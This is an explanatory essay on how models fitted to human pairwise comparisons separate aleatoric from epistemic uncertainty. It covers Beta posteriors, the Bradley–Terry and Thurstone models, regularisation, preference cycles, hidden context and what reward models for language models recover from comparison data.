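# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in models learned from human pairwise comparisons

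## How comparisons become a model, and two ways to predict 50%

A pairwise comparison is a judgment between two options, such as which of two essays is better written, which of two drinks tastes sweeter, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Psychologists and statisticians have fitted models to such judgments since the 1920s. A fitted model places the options on a common scale and predicts the probability that a person or a population will choose one option over another. A prediction near 50% is harder to interpret than one near 0% or 100%, because it can come from a shortage of data or from a preference that really is close, unstable or divided.

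A model that starts out neutral between two options will give each a 50% chance of being chosen next if nobody has ever compared them and there is no other information about them. It will make the same prediction if people have compared them 1,000 times and the answers split 500 to 500.

The cases differ in how closely the data pin down the preference probability, meaning the chance that the person or population in question chooses one option over the other. Call it *p*. A convenient way to write down a state of knowledge about *p* is a Beta distribution, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of *p* is as plausible as any other. Each answer for one option then adds 1 to *a*, and each answer for the other adds 1 to *b*, provided that the answers are independent and *p* stays the same throughout. The outcome is the posterior,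 the probability distribution that combines the starting assumption with the comparisons. The first pair stays at Beta(1,1). The second arrives at Beta(501,501). The general formulas are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)},$$

and they give the following picture.

| | Never compared | Split 500 to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over *p* | Beta(1,1) | Beta(501,501) |
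| Predicted chance of the next answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of *p* | 0.29 | 0.016 |
| Central 95% range for *p* | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.469 to 0.531 |
| Prediction after ten more answers, all for one option | 0.92 | 0.505 |

Ten one-sided answers overturn the first prediction but barely change the second. Statisticians have long treated comparisons this way. *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation* (Davidson and Solomon, 1973) used starting distributions of this kind, which are easy to update. Education researchers have recently taken up the idea for marking student work. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gray and colleagues model the preferences within pairs directly with Beta distributions.

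Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next answer that would remain even if we knew the preference probability exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the preference probability itself, or about the utilities behind it, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. For the 500–500 pair, almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric. This pair also has an intermediate preference, meaning a preference probability that is well away from 0 and 1 and would stay there however many comparisons people made. For the never-compared pair, the epistemic uncertainty is large and the amount of aleatoric uncertainty is unknown. If *p* turns out to be 0.98, the answers will be nearly predictable, but if it turns out to be 0.5, they will be as unpredictable as the answers for the 500–500 pair.

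Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point with a coin. A Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging over the possible values of the coin's bias. The average is 1/2 if every bias is equally likely, and also 1/2 if the coin is certainly fair, so the prediction doesn't distinguish ignorance from known randomness. Their other example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of this as of a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately, but it does matter when that person can postpone the decision or collect more data.

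Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to a model and the information it uses. For example, if the 1,000 answers came from a mixed group and the analyst later learns something relevant about each respondent, such as age, part of what looked like chance may become predictable. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that machine-learning researchers also apply "aleatoric" to several different quantities, including the randomness in the data and a model's current estimate of the uncertainty that more data would not remove. That estimate can be far off when there is little data. The definition above refers to the actual preference probability, not a model's estimate of it.

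### Latent utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Using a separate Beta distribution for every pair soon becomes impractical. One hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and data on one pair doesn't inform the others. Even after a thousand comparisons of A with B and another thousand of B with C, the distribution for A against C would still be a flat Beta(1,1). Most models avoid this by assuming that each option has a latent utility, an unobserved number that explains people's choices. A link function, a rising S-shaped curve, then turns the difference between two utilities into a preference probability.

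The best-known model of this kind bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to a 1928 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Its link is the logistic function σ:

$$P(a \succ b)=\sigma(u_a-u_b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_a-u_b)}}.$$

Here *a* ≻ *b* means that the respondent chooses *a* over *b*, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the two utilities. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Older texts write the same model with a positive "worth" for each option, $\pi_a=e^{u_a}$, so that

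$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a+\pi_b}.$$

An option with three times the worth of its rival wins three comparisons in four.

Fitting runs the formula in the other direction, from answers to utilities. Let $w_{ab}$ be the number of times that respondents chose *a* over *b*. If the answers are independent, a given set of utilities assigns the observed choices a probability proportional to

$$L(u)=\prod_{a<b}\sigma(u_a-u_b)^{\,w_{ab}}\;\sigma(u_b-u_a)^{\,w_{ba}}.$$

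This is the likelihood, and maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the utilities that make it largest. Software usually maximises its logarithm, which is a sum with one term per comparison:

$$\log L(u)=\sum_{k}\log\sigma\big(u_{\text{chosen},k}-u_{\text{rejected},k}\big).$$

A term in the log-likelihood is close to zero when the utilities strongly favour the chosen option, and very negative when they strongly favour the rejected one. At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals the number it actually won.

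A worked example in Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, shows how the shared scale lets the model predict choices between items that nobody compared. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of one product. Version 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons, and nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, which correspond to utilities of 0, 1.57, 0.75 and 0.28 when version 1 is set to zero. The model predicts that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time, based on how both compared with versions 1 and 2. This assumes that one number per version can account for all the choices. Bradley tested that assumption against a model with a separate probability for each pair that tasters had compared. The test statistic was 2.02 with 2 degrees of freedom, about what chance alone would produce.

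Such borrowing is possible only when a chain of comparisons connects the two options. Without a chain, as with the never-compared pair at the start, the likelihood is the same whatever the difference between their utilities, so a prediction of 50% comes entirely from the model's starting assumptions.

The main alternative to the logistic link is the normal, or probit, link, which uses the cumulative normal curve. It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose 1927 law of comparative judgment also lets each option have its own spread. If the utilities are suitably rescaled, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Bradley says the same from experience, citing a comparison on tests of typewriter carbon paper. The choice between the two links is therefore mostly a matter of convenience with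 ordinary amounts of data.

### The zero and the unit of the scale

The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the analyst has to choose one. Some analysts set one option's utility to zero. Bradley makes the worths sum to 1, which also only shifts the utilities, because multiplying every worth by a constant adds a constant to every utility.

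The unit is arbitrary too, for a reason that involves the noise in people's judgments. Both links follow from a simple account of choice. At the moment of judgment each option has a momentary value, equal to its utility plus some random noise, and the respondent picks the option whose momentary value is higher. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explains that normally distributed noise leads to the probit link, while noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, leads to the logistic one. If *s* is the size of the noise, the preference probability is

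$$P(a \succ b)=F\!\left(\frac{u_a-u_b}{s}\right),$$

where *F* is the link function for noise of unit size. Doubling the utilities and *s* together leaves every probability as it was. (Doubling the utilities alone does not: in the Bradley–Terry model a prediction of 73% would become 88%.) Comparisons can therefore reveal the ratio of a utility difference to the noise, and neither of the two separately. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, starts from the same restriction for choices among several options: observed choices carry information only about utility differences, and they leave the scale undetermined.

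Analysts settle this by assuming a value for the noise variance. The Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to Gumbel noise with a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64, on each option (π here is the circle constant). For the normal model, analysts usually set the variance to 1. A utility difference of 1 is therefore measured relative to the assumed judgment noise, not in units of pleasure or money. This limits comparisons between people. If separate fits put tea 2 units above coffee for one person and 1 unit above it for another, the first person may prefer tea more strongly or may answer more consistently.

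### Why comparisons, and where people use them

One reason to infer utilities from comparisons instead of asking people for numbers is that ratings are inconsistent. One examiner may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and Jayasinghe and colleagues note that even a single assessor marking essays can be inconsistent, whereas people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, make a similar case about subjective assessments in general, using the example of a radiologist ordering X-ray images by how strongly they show a disease. Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019) point out in *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* that comparisons can also be quicker to give. Bradley came to the method through work on taste and smell, where no natural measuring scale exists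 and a taster's senses tire after a few samples.

A forced choice, which allows only "first" or "second", yields at most one bit of information, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of options. Because the options share a utility scale, people don't have to compare every pair. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 data sets from educational assessment suggesting that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough for a reliable scale.

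These models were first used in psychometrics, the measurement of psychological quantities. Economists and market researchers fit closely related models to choices between products or means of transport, and chess federations rate players with a variant, the Elo system. In robotics, people watch two recordings of a robot's movements and say which they prefer, and researchers then train the robot to maximize the utility fitted to those preferences.

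Developers of language models do much the same with text. Annotators see a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. From their choices the developers train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses, and they then use the scores to adjust the language model itself. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe Bradley–Terry as the dominant approach here as well. For a prompt *x* and responses *y* and *y′*, the formula becomes

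$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),$$

and training maximises the same log-likelihood as before. The score *r*(*x*, *y*) takes the place of the utility. Because a network computes it from the text, the model also assigns scores to responses that nobody has ever compared.

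## What one utility number per option cannot express

A Bradley–Terry model can represent graded preferences. A utility gap of 0.41, for example, means that people choose one option over the other 60% of the time. But the utilities don't show how well the data support that figure. Many sets of preference probabilities also can't be represented by positions on a single scale, since 100 options have 4,950 pairwise probabilities and the model has only 99 free numbers to fit them.

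### Three wins out of three

Suppose people compare A with B three times and choose A every time. The likelihood, $\sigma(u_A-u_B)^3$, is 0.13 when the gap $u_A-u_B$ is 0, 0.39 when it is 1 and 0.86 when it is 3. It keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so maximum-likelihood fitting gives an infinite gap and a 100% predicted chance that A is chosen. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, discusses the same problem with five wins out of five and remarks that five games cannot justify a literal probability of one. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, says the problem arises because maximum likelihood in effect starts from a flat distribution over all possible scores, which puts nearly all its weight on enormous values.

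Fitted gaps can be infinite even if every option has both wins and losses. Suppose that A and B split their comparisons with each other, C and D do the same, and A and B win every comparison against C and D. The fitted gap between the two pairs is then infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) cites Ford's 1957 proof that the estimates are all finite if and only if the options cannot be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. When this condition fails, the fitted probability for a pair depends on the chains of wins between its members. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 if chains run in both directions and is exactly 0 or 1 if they run in only one. If no chain exists, any value fits equally well.

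Large utility gaps make such failures more likely. The information a comparison provides about the gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but 0.045 when the gap is 3. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) proves that, with *d* options, the chance of failure is at most 2/√*d* if the comparisons, weighted by this information, connect the options well enough.

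Reward modelling is especially prone to this problem. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that preference datasets often contain only one or a few labels per pair of responses, while the models have billions of parameters. Standard training treats each label as if the chosen response should be preferred with probability 1. As *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, a model can reach that target only with an infinite reward gap, even if the chosen response is just slightly better.

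The usual cure is regularisation, which pulls the utilities towards each other or towards a common centre. Ridge regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood. Glickman describes two alternatives that work by adding imaginary data. One gives each option a small number δ of extra wins against every other option. The other gives each option a weighted win and a weighted loss against a "phantom player" with a utility of zero. With just two options, δ extra wins on each side lead to the estimate

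$$\hat p=\frac{w_{AB}+\delta}{w_{AB}+w_{BA}+2\delta}.$$

Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how probable a second win should be after a single win and no other information. An answer of 99% gives δ = 1/98, and two-thirds gives δ = 1. With δ = 1, the estimate is also the posterior mean under a Beta(1,1) prior, but the fitted gap leaves out the posterior's spread.

| A's record against B | Fitted probability | Fitted utility gap | Standard deviation of *p* |
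|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win out of 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 199 wins out of 298 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.027 |
| 3 wins out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| 799 wins out of 998 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.013 |

Stronger regularisation makes the ambiguity worse for small gaps. If δ is 4.5, one win in a single comparison and 5,500 wins in 10,000 comparisons both give a fitted probability of 55% and a gap of 0.20. The 10,000 comparisons establish that the options are nearly equal, but after the single comparison the true preference could easily be 95%.

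An analyst who still has the comparisons can recover the missing information, for example by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. Glickman recommends choosing δ again in each refit, because standard errors from one final fit ignore the uncertainty in that choice. But the result is a second number alongside the utility, and a system that receives only the utilities cannot reconstruct it.

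### Cycles

Now suppose that data are plentiful, with 100 comparisons per pair, and that people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. Every option wins 90 comparisons against one rival and 10 against the other, or 100 out of 200. The best fit must make each option's expected wins match its actual wins, and only equal utilities do that. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, even though people's answers are fairly easy to predict. With 100,000 comparisons per pair, the utilities would be estimated more precisely, but the predictions would be just as wrong.

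The cause is a constraint on differences. Whatever the utilities are,

$$(u_A-u_B)+(u_B-u_C)+(u_C-u_A)=0.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, each of these differences is the log-odds of a choice, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of that choice. The log-odds of 90% are 2.2, so the three pairs in the cycle add up to 6.6 instead of zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures misfit by squaring this sum and averaging the result over random triples of responses. This average, the "triangle-curl", is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The paper studies direct preference optimization, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It proves that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity but not the error from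 triangle-curl.

Preferences can violate the constraint without forming a cycle. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time, the options have a clear order. But if the first two probabilities are 70%, the model requires the third to be 84%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted model predicts 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C, so all three predictions are wrong.

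*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers a weaker requirement, that the higher score go to whichever response the majority prefers. It shows that a reward model can meet this requirement if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. If three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

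A population of people who each have a consistent ranking could not produce the 90% cycle. Each person can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%, and here they add up to 270%. Some people would have to have cyclic preferences themselves, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair.

It is less clear how common cycles are in real preference data. Liu and colleagues assume that at least three labellers each draw a ranking at random, with some responses more likely than others to be near the top. Under that assumption, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, but this doesn't imply that cycles are frequent or strong. Small samples also produce spurious cycles. If people are indifferent between three options and each pair is compared once, the answers form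 a cycle a quarter of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives less weight to weak cycles, in which the most evenly split pair is near 50%.

Some developers deal with cycles before training the reward model. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the labels with a reference reward model that matches human judgments, and corrects or down-weights the labels that create cycles. This makes the data easier to fit, but it can remove cycles that were part of people's actual preferences. Other methods change the model so that it can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a General Preference Model that does this by giving each response several numbers instead of one. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each match-up into a part that follows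 from a consistent ranking and a cyclic part.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

People who disagree may differ in how much they care, as well as in which option they prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a single utility per option represents when they do. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the model, such as the respondent's identity, the criterion they applied, or a passing error of judgment. The utility of option *a* becomes *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context, and each answer favours the option with the higher utility for the current *z*. The preference probability *p*(*a*, *b*) is therefore the share of contexts in which *a* has the higher utility, with ties counting as one half.

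Their Theorem 3.1 assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for each option. Under these conditions, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as their Borda counts, where

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

is the average probability that *a* wins against an option drawn from the full set $\mathcal A$. (An option counts as winning half the time against itself.) The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

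The proof starts from the condition that holds at the best fit. If $\hat u$ denotes the fitted scores and λ the strength of the ridge penalty, then every option *a* satisfies

$$\lambda\hat u(a)+\sum_{c\in\mathcal A}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=|\mathcal A|\cdot\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

Without the penalty, this is the rule that expected wins equal actual wins. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every option. An option with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score, and vice versa.

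Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of utility from having option A instead of option B, while the other 40% lose 10 units. People choose A over B 60% of the time, so A's fitted score is higher by 0.41. But the average effect on utility is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If the minority lost 0.1 units instead of 10, the average effect would be +0.56, but the comparisons would be the same because they don't record the size of each person's gain or loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that an option's Borda count is the average, over hidden contexts, of its percentile rank among all the options.

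Some of this information is missing from the comparisons themselves, not just from the single score, because a forced choice doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an option. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If B's two values are 1 and −3 instead, A is better on average. People split 50–50 in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can tell the two populations apart.

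In another of their examples, the single score loses information that the comparisons contain. Option A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities agree with this order in every pair, since 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that people will choose A over B about 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If the analyst drops C and refits the model, A moves back above B. The order of A and B therefore depends on how each compares with C, even though C has the lowest average utility.

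Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on simulated data, in which the options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options of 0.8 or more, half the population valued each at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. These options therefore had the highest average utility. But ordinary preference learning gave scores that closely followed the Borda count, which scores these options the same as options worth only about 0.35 to 0.45.

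The fitted scores do order the options by average utility if the deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Random slips of judgment may come close to having such deviations, but persistent disagreement, where the same people would give the same opposing answers again, often won't. As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of a single value.

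Hidden context can mislead even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers respondents who don't fully attend to a comparison and fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. If these defaults can be expressed as a score for each response, the fitted score is the sum of that default score and a scaled-down version of the considered preference. Suppose one response is better by 1 unit on reflection, inattention halves this advantage, and the default favours the other response by 0.8. The fitted gap is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The model correctly predicts that people will choose the better response only 43% of the time, but its scores rank the worse response higher.

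### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues treat these failures in a common framework, which starts from the data and not from assumed utilities. Each comparison is a triple of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Let $q_x(y,y')$ be the probability that a triple contains prompt *x*, with *y* chosen and *y′* rejected. The preference information in the data is then

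$$\omega_x(y,y')=\frac{q_x(y,y')}{q_x(y,y')+q_x(y',y)},$$

which is the share of comparisons between the two responses that *y* wins. Pukdee and colleagues call it the conditional preference distribution. It exists whether or not anyone has a utility function.

A Bradley–Terry model can represent this distribution exactly if and only if the odds for every pair that occurs in the data are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response:

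$$\frac{q_x(y,y')}{q_x(y',y)}=\frac{h_x(y)}{h_x(y')}.$$

The condition always holds when the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, given the prompt. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the "chosen" source to its probability under the "rejected" source. A response that is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones scores 1.1. Conversely, any preference probabilities that satisfy the condition can be produced by some pair of independent sources. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for independence as a rough diagnostic. For example, if annotators create the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may be a poor fit.

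When the condition fails, training still converges on something definite. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from constants, the training loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega_x(y,y')\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the average weights each pair by its frequency in the data. Training thus finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, which statisticians call a projection. In the 90% cycle, the closest model predicts 50% for every pair, and its average divergence from the true preferences is 0.37 per comparison.

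Because pairs are weighted by frequency, the choice of which pairs people compare most often can greatly change the scores, even when their preferences stay the same. If almost all the comparisons in the cycle are between A and B or between B and C, the closest model predicts about 90% for each of those pairs. It also predicts that people will choose A over C about 99% of the time, when they actually do so 10% of the time.

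A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues shows how this kind of error differs from error caused by too little data. They trained models on preferences that satisfied the Bradley–Terry condition, and on altered preferences that violated it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry model. With 128 triples, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the original preferences and 10.2 for the altered ones. With 131,072 triples, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining difference came from the form of the model. Checking only whether the scores were stable would not reveal it.

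### When the score difference is right

None of this counts against the Bradley–Terry model where its assumptions hold. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the preference probabilities satisfy the condition above, and the network is flexible enough to represent them, then the scores that minimise the expected loss reproduce the preference probability for essentially every pair that occurs in the data. A true preference of 60% becomes a score gap of 0.41, and one of 50% becomes a gap of zero. With 10,000 direct comparisons, the standard error of the 0.41 gap is 0.02. Differences between scores therefore represent intermediate preferences rather than forcing every pair into a winner and a loser, and a model with a more elaborate structure would add nothing about those preferences in this case.

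The amount of data needed to order two responses correctly depends partly on the size of the gap between them, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. The model orders them correctly as long as the error in its estimate of the gap is smaller than the true gap. If the preferred response's share must be two standard errors above 50%, establishing the direction of a 60–40 preference takes about 100 direct comparisons, and a 51–49 preference takes about 10,000.

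The other factor is connectivity, which measures how strongly any difference between two candidate scoring functions would show up in the pairs that people compared. For a simple list of options, it depends on how well the comparisons link the options, and it is zero if the options fall into unconnected groups. Pukdee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in the gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity. In their simulations, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped when the margins were large, but did little when the margins were too small for the model to learn the order anyway.

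To look for the same pattern in real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons for general instruction-following. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, had fairly large margins but low connectivity to the test data, and were 74% and 75% accurate. The model trained on SHP, which compares Reddit replies, had smaller margins but much higher connectivity, and was 78% accurate. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the largest margins and 82% accuracy. Four datasets are not many, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test, but margins alone would not have predicted SHP's advantage over the two safety datasets.

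## Thurstone's model: a spread for each option

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option the same amount of noise. But people may judge some options much more consistently than others, and Thurstone's 1927 model allows for this by giving each option a mean and a spread. The spread measures how much the option's momentary value varies from one judgment to the next. A large spread keeps preference probabilities close to 50% however many comparisons people make. The spread is easy to mistake for the analyst's uncertainty, because a mean with a spread looks like an estimate with an error bar.

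### The law of comparative judgment

People who compare the same two options repeatedly don't always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone inferred that a person's reaction to each option varies between occasions. He called this reaction the "discriminal process" and left its nature open. The most common reaction to an option marks its position on the scale, which corresponds to its latent utility. The standard deviation of the reactions is the option's discriminal dispersion, or spread. A handwriting sample that strikes the same reader as excellent on one occasion and mediocre on the next has a large dispersion. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described the dispersion as the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of a stimulus.

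A psychological scale has no spacing of its own, so for a single observer Thurstone chose the spacing that makes the reactions to an option follow a normal distribution. He therefore didn't regard normality as an assumption in this case. It can still fail a test, because the same spacing has to make the reactions to the other options normal too.

The law relates the distance between two options to the proportion of judgments that favour the first:

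$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the dispersions (σ is now a standard deviation, not the logistic function). The number $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion converted to standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The symbol *r* is the correlation between the two options' fluctuations within the same judgment.

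Thurstone gave reasons why the correlation *r* could be positive or negative. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting samples, which makes *r* positive, and the shared error cancels when the reader compares them. Contrast makes *r* negative, because an unusually good sample can make the one beside it look worse. If two options are 1 unit apart and both have a spread of 1, people choose the better one 76% of the time when *r* is 0, 84% when it is 0.5 and 72% when it is −0.5.

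The paper distinguishes five cases of the law. Case I is the full equation for one observer who judges every pair many times. Thurstone still had to assume that *r* is the same for all pairs, because otherwise each new pair would add an unknown along with its equation. Case II applies the equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once, so the spread includes differences between people. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume a normal curve for a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against" particular features.

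Case III sets *r* to zero but lets the spreads differ. Case IV is a linear approximation to Case III for spreads that are not too far apart, which made the arithmetic easier to do by hand. Case V sets all the spreads equal. Thurstone considered it suitable for rough measurement and wrote that nobody should assume equal spreads without an experimental test.

### From spreads to a preference probability

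In modern notation, Case III treats the momentary values of A and B as independent normal variables, $X_A$ with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and $X_B$ with mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$. The respondent chooses A when $X_A-X_B$ is positive. A difference between independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is $\mu_A-\mu_B$, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, because fluctuations in either option can change the answer. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into a standard normal variable *Z*, so

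$$P(A\succ B)=P\!\left(Z>-\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In Case V the denominator is the same for every pair, which gives the ordinary probit model.

Suppose A's mean is 1 unit above B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.71, and people choose A 92% of the time. If the means stay the same but B's spread is 2, the standard deviation is 2.06, and people choose A 69% of the time. If B's spread is 10, they choose A 54% of the time.

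When spreads are unequal, the same proportion can also correspond to different distances. Thurstone's example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has three specimens, with B's spread 1.5 times A's and C's 1.5 times B's. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. An analyst using Case V would conclude that the two distances are equal, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B.

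The extra parameters let the model fit some preferences that a Bradley–Terry model can't. For example, Case III can come as close as we like to the earlier pattern of 70% for A over B, B over C and A over C. With means of 0.532, 0.0074 and 0 and spreads of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, it predicts 70%, 70% and 70.3%. But it can't produce a cycle of majority preferences, because the formula gives more than 50% for A over B exactly when A's mean is higher, whatever the spreads, and the means put the options in a single order.

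Thurstone tested whether unequal spreads improve the fit to data. For *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, he asked 250 high-school students in Chicago which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs among 13 groups. An option with a large spread gets results closer to 50% against all its rivals, so he estimated each group's spread from how little its results varied from one rival to another. The predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by 0.0355 on average with equal spreads (Case V) and by 0.0249 with unequal spreads (Case III).

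Case III has 12 more free numbers, so it should fit somewhat better even if the true spreads were equal. With 250 students, sampling error alone would cause an average discrepancy of about 0.025 for an evenly split pair and 0.015 for a 90–10 pair. Case V's discrepancy is therefore larger than chance would explain, while Case III's is fairly close to the chance level. The largest estimated spread was for Jews, which Thurstone took to mean that the students' attitudes varied more towards them than towards any other group. Since each student judged each pair only once, we can't tell from the data how much of any spread came from disagreement between students and how much from individual students wavering.

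### Why the spread is not an error bar

The spread is part of the aleatoric uncertainty. An analyst who knew that A's mean was 1 unit above B's and that the spreads were 0.5 and 2 would still give A only a 69% chance of being preferred. Further comparisons would confirm that figure without moving it towards 0% or 100%.

Uncertainty about the means is a separate quantity, and Thurstone's 1927 paper includes a formula for it, which he used to decide how much weight each observed proportion should get. The standard error of the estimated distance between two options is

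$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}{\varphi(x_{12})}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where *p* is the observed proportion, *N* is the number of judgments and φ is the height of the normal curve at $x_{12}$. Suppose that both spreads are 1 and people choose A in 76 comparisons out of 100. The estimated distance is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.19. If they choose A in 7,600 out of 10,000, the distance is still 1.0 and the spreads are still 1, but the standard error is 0.019.

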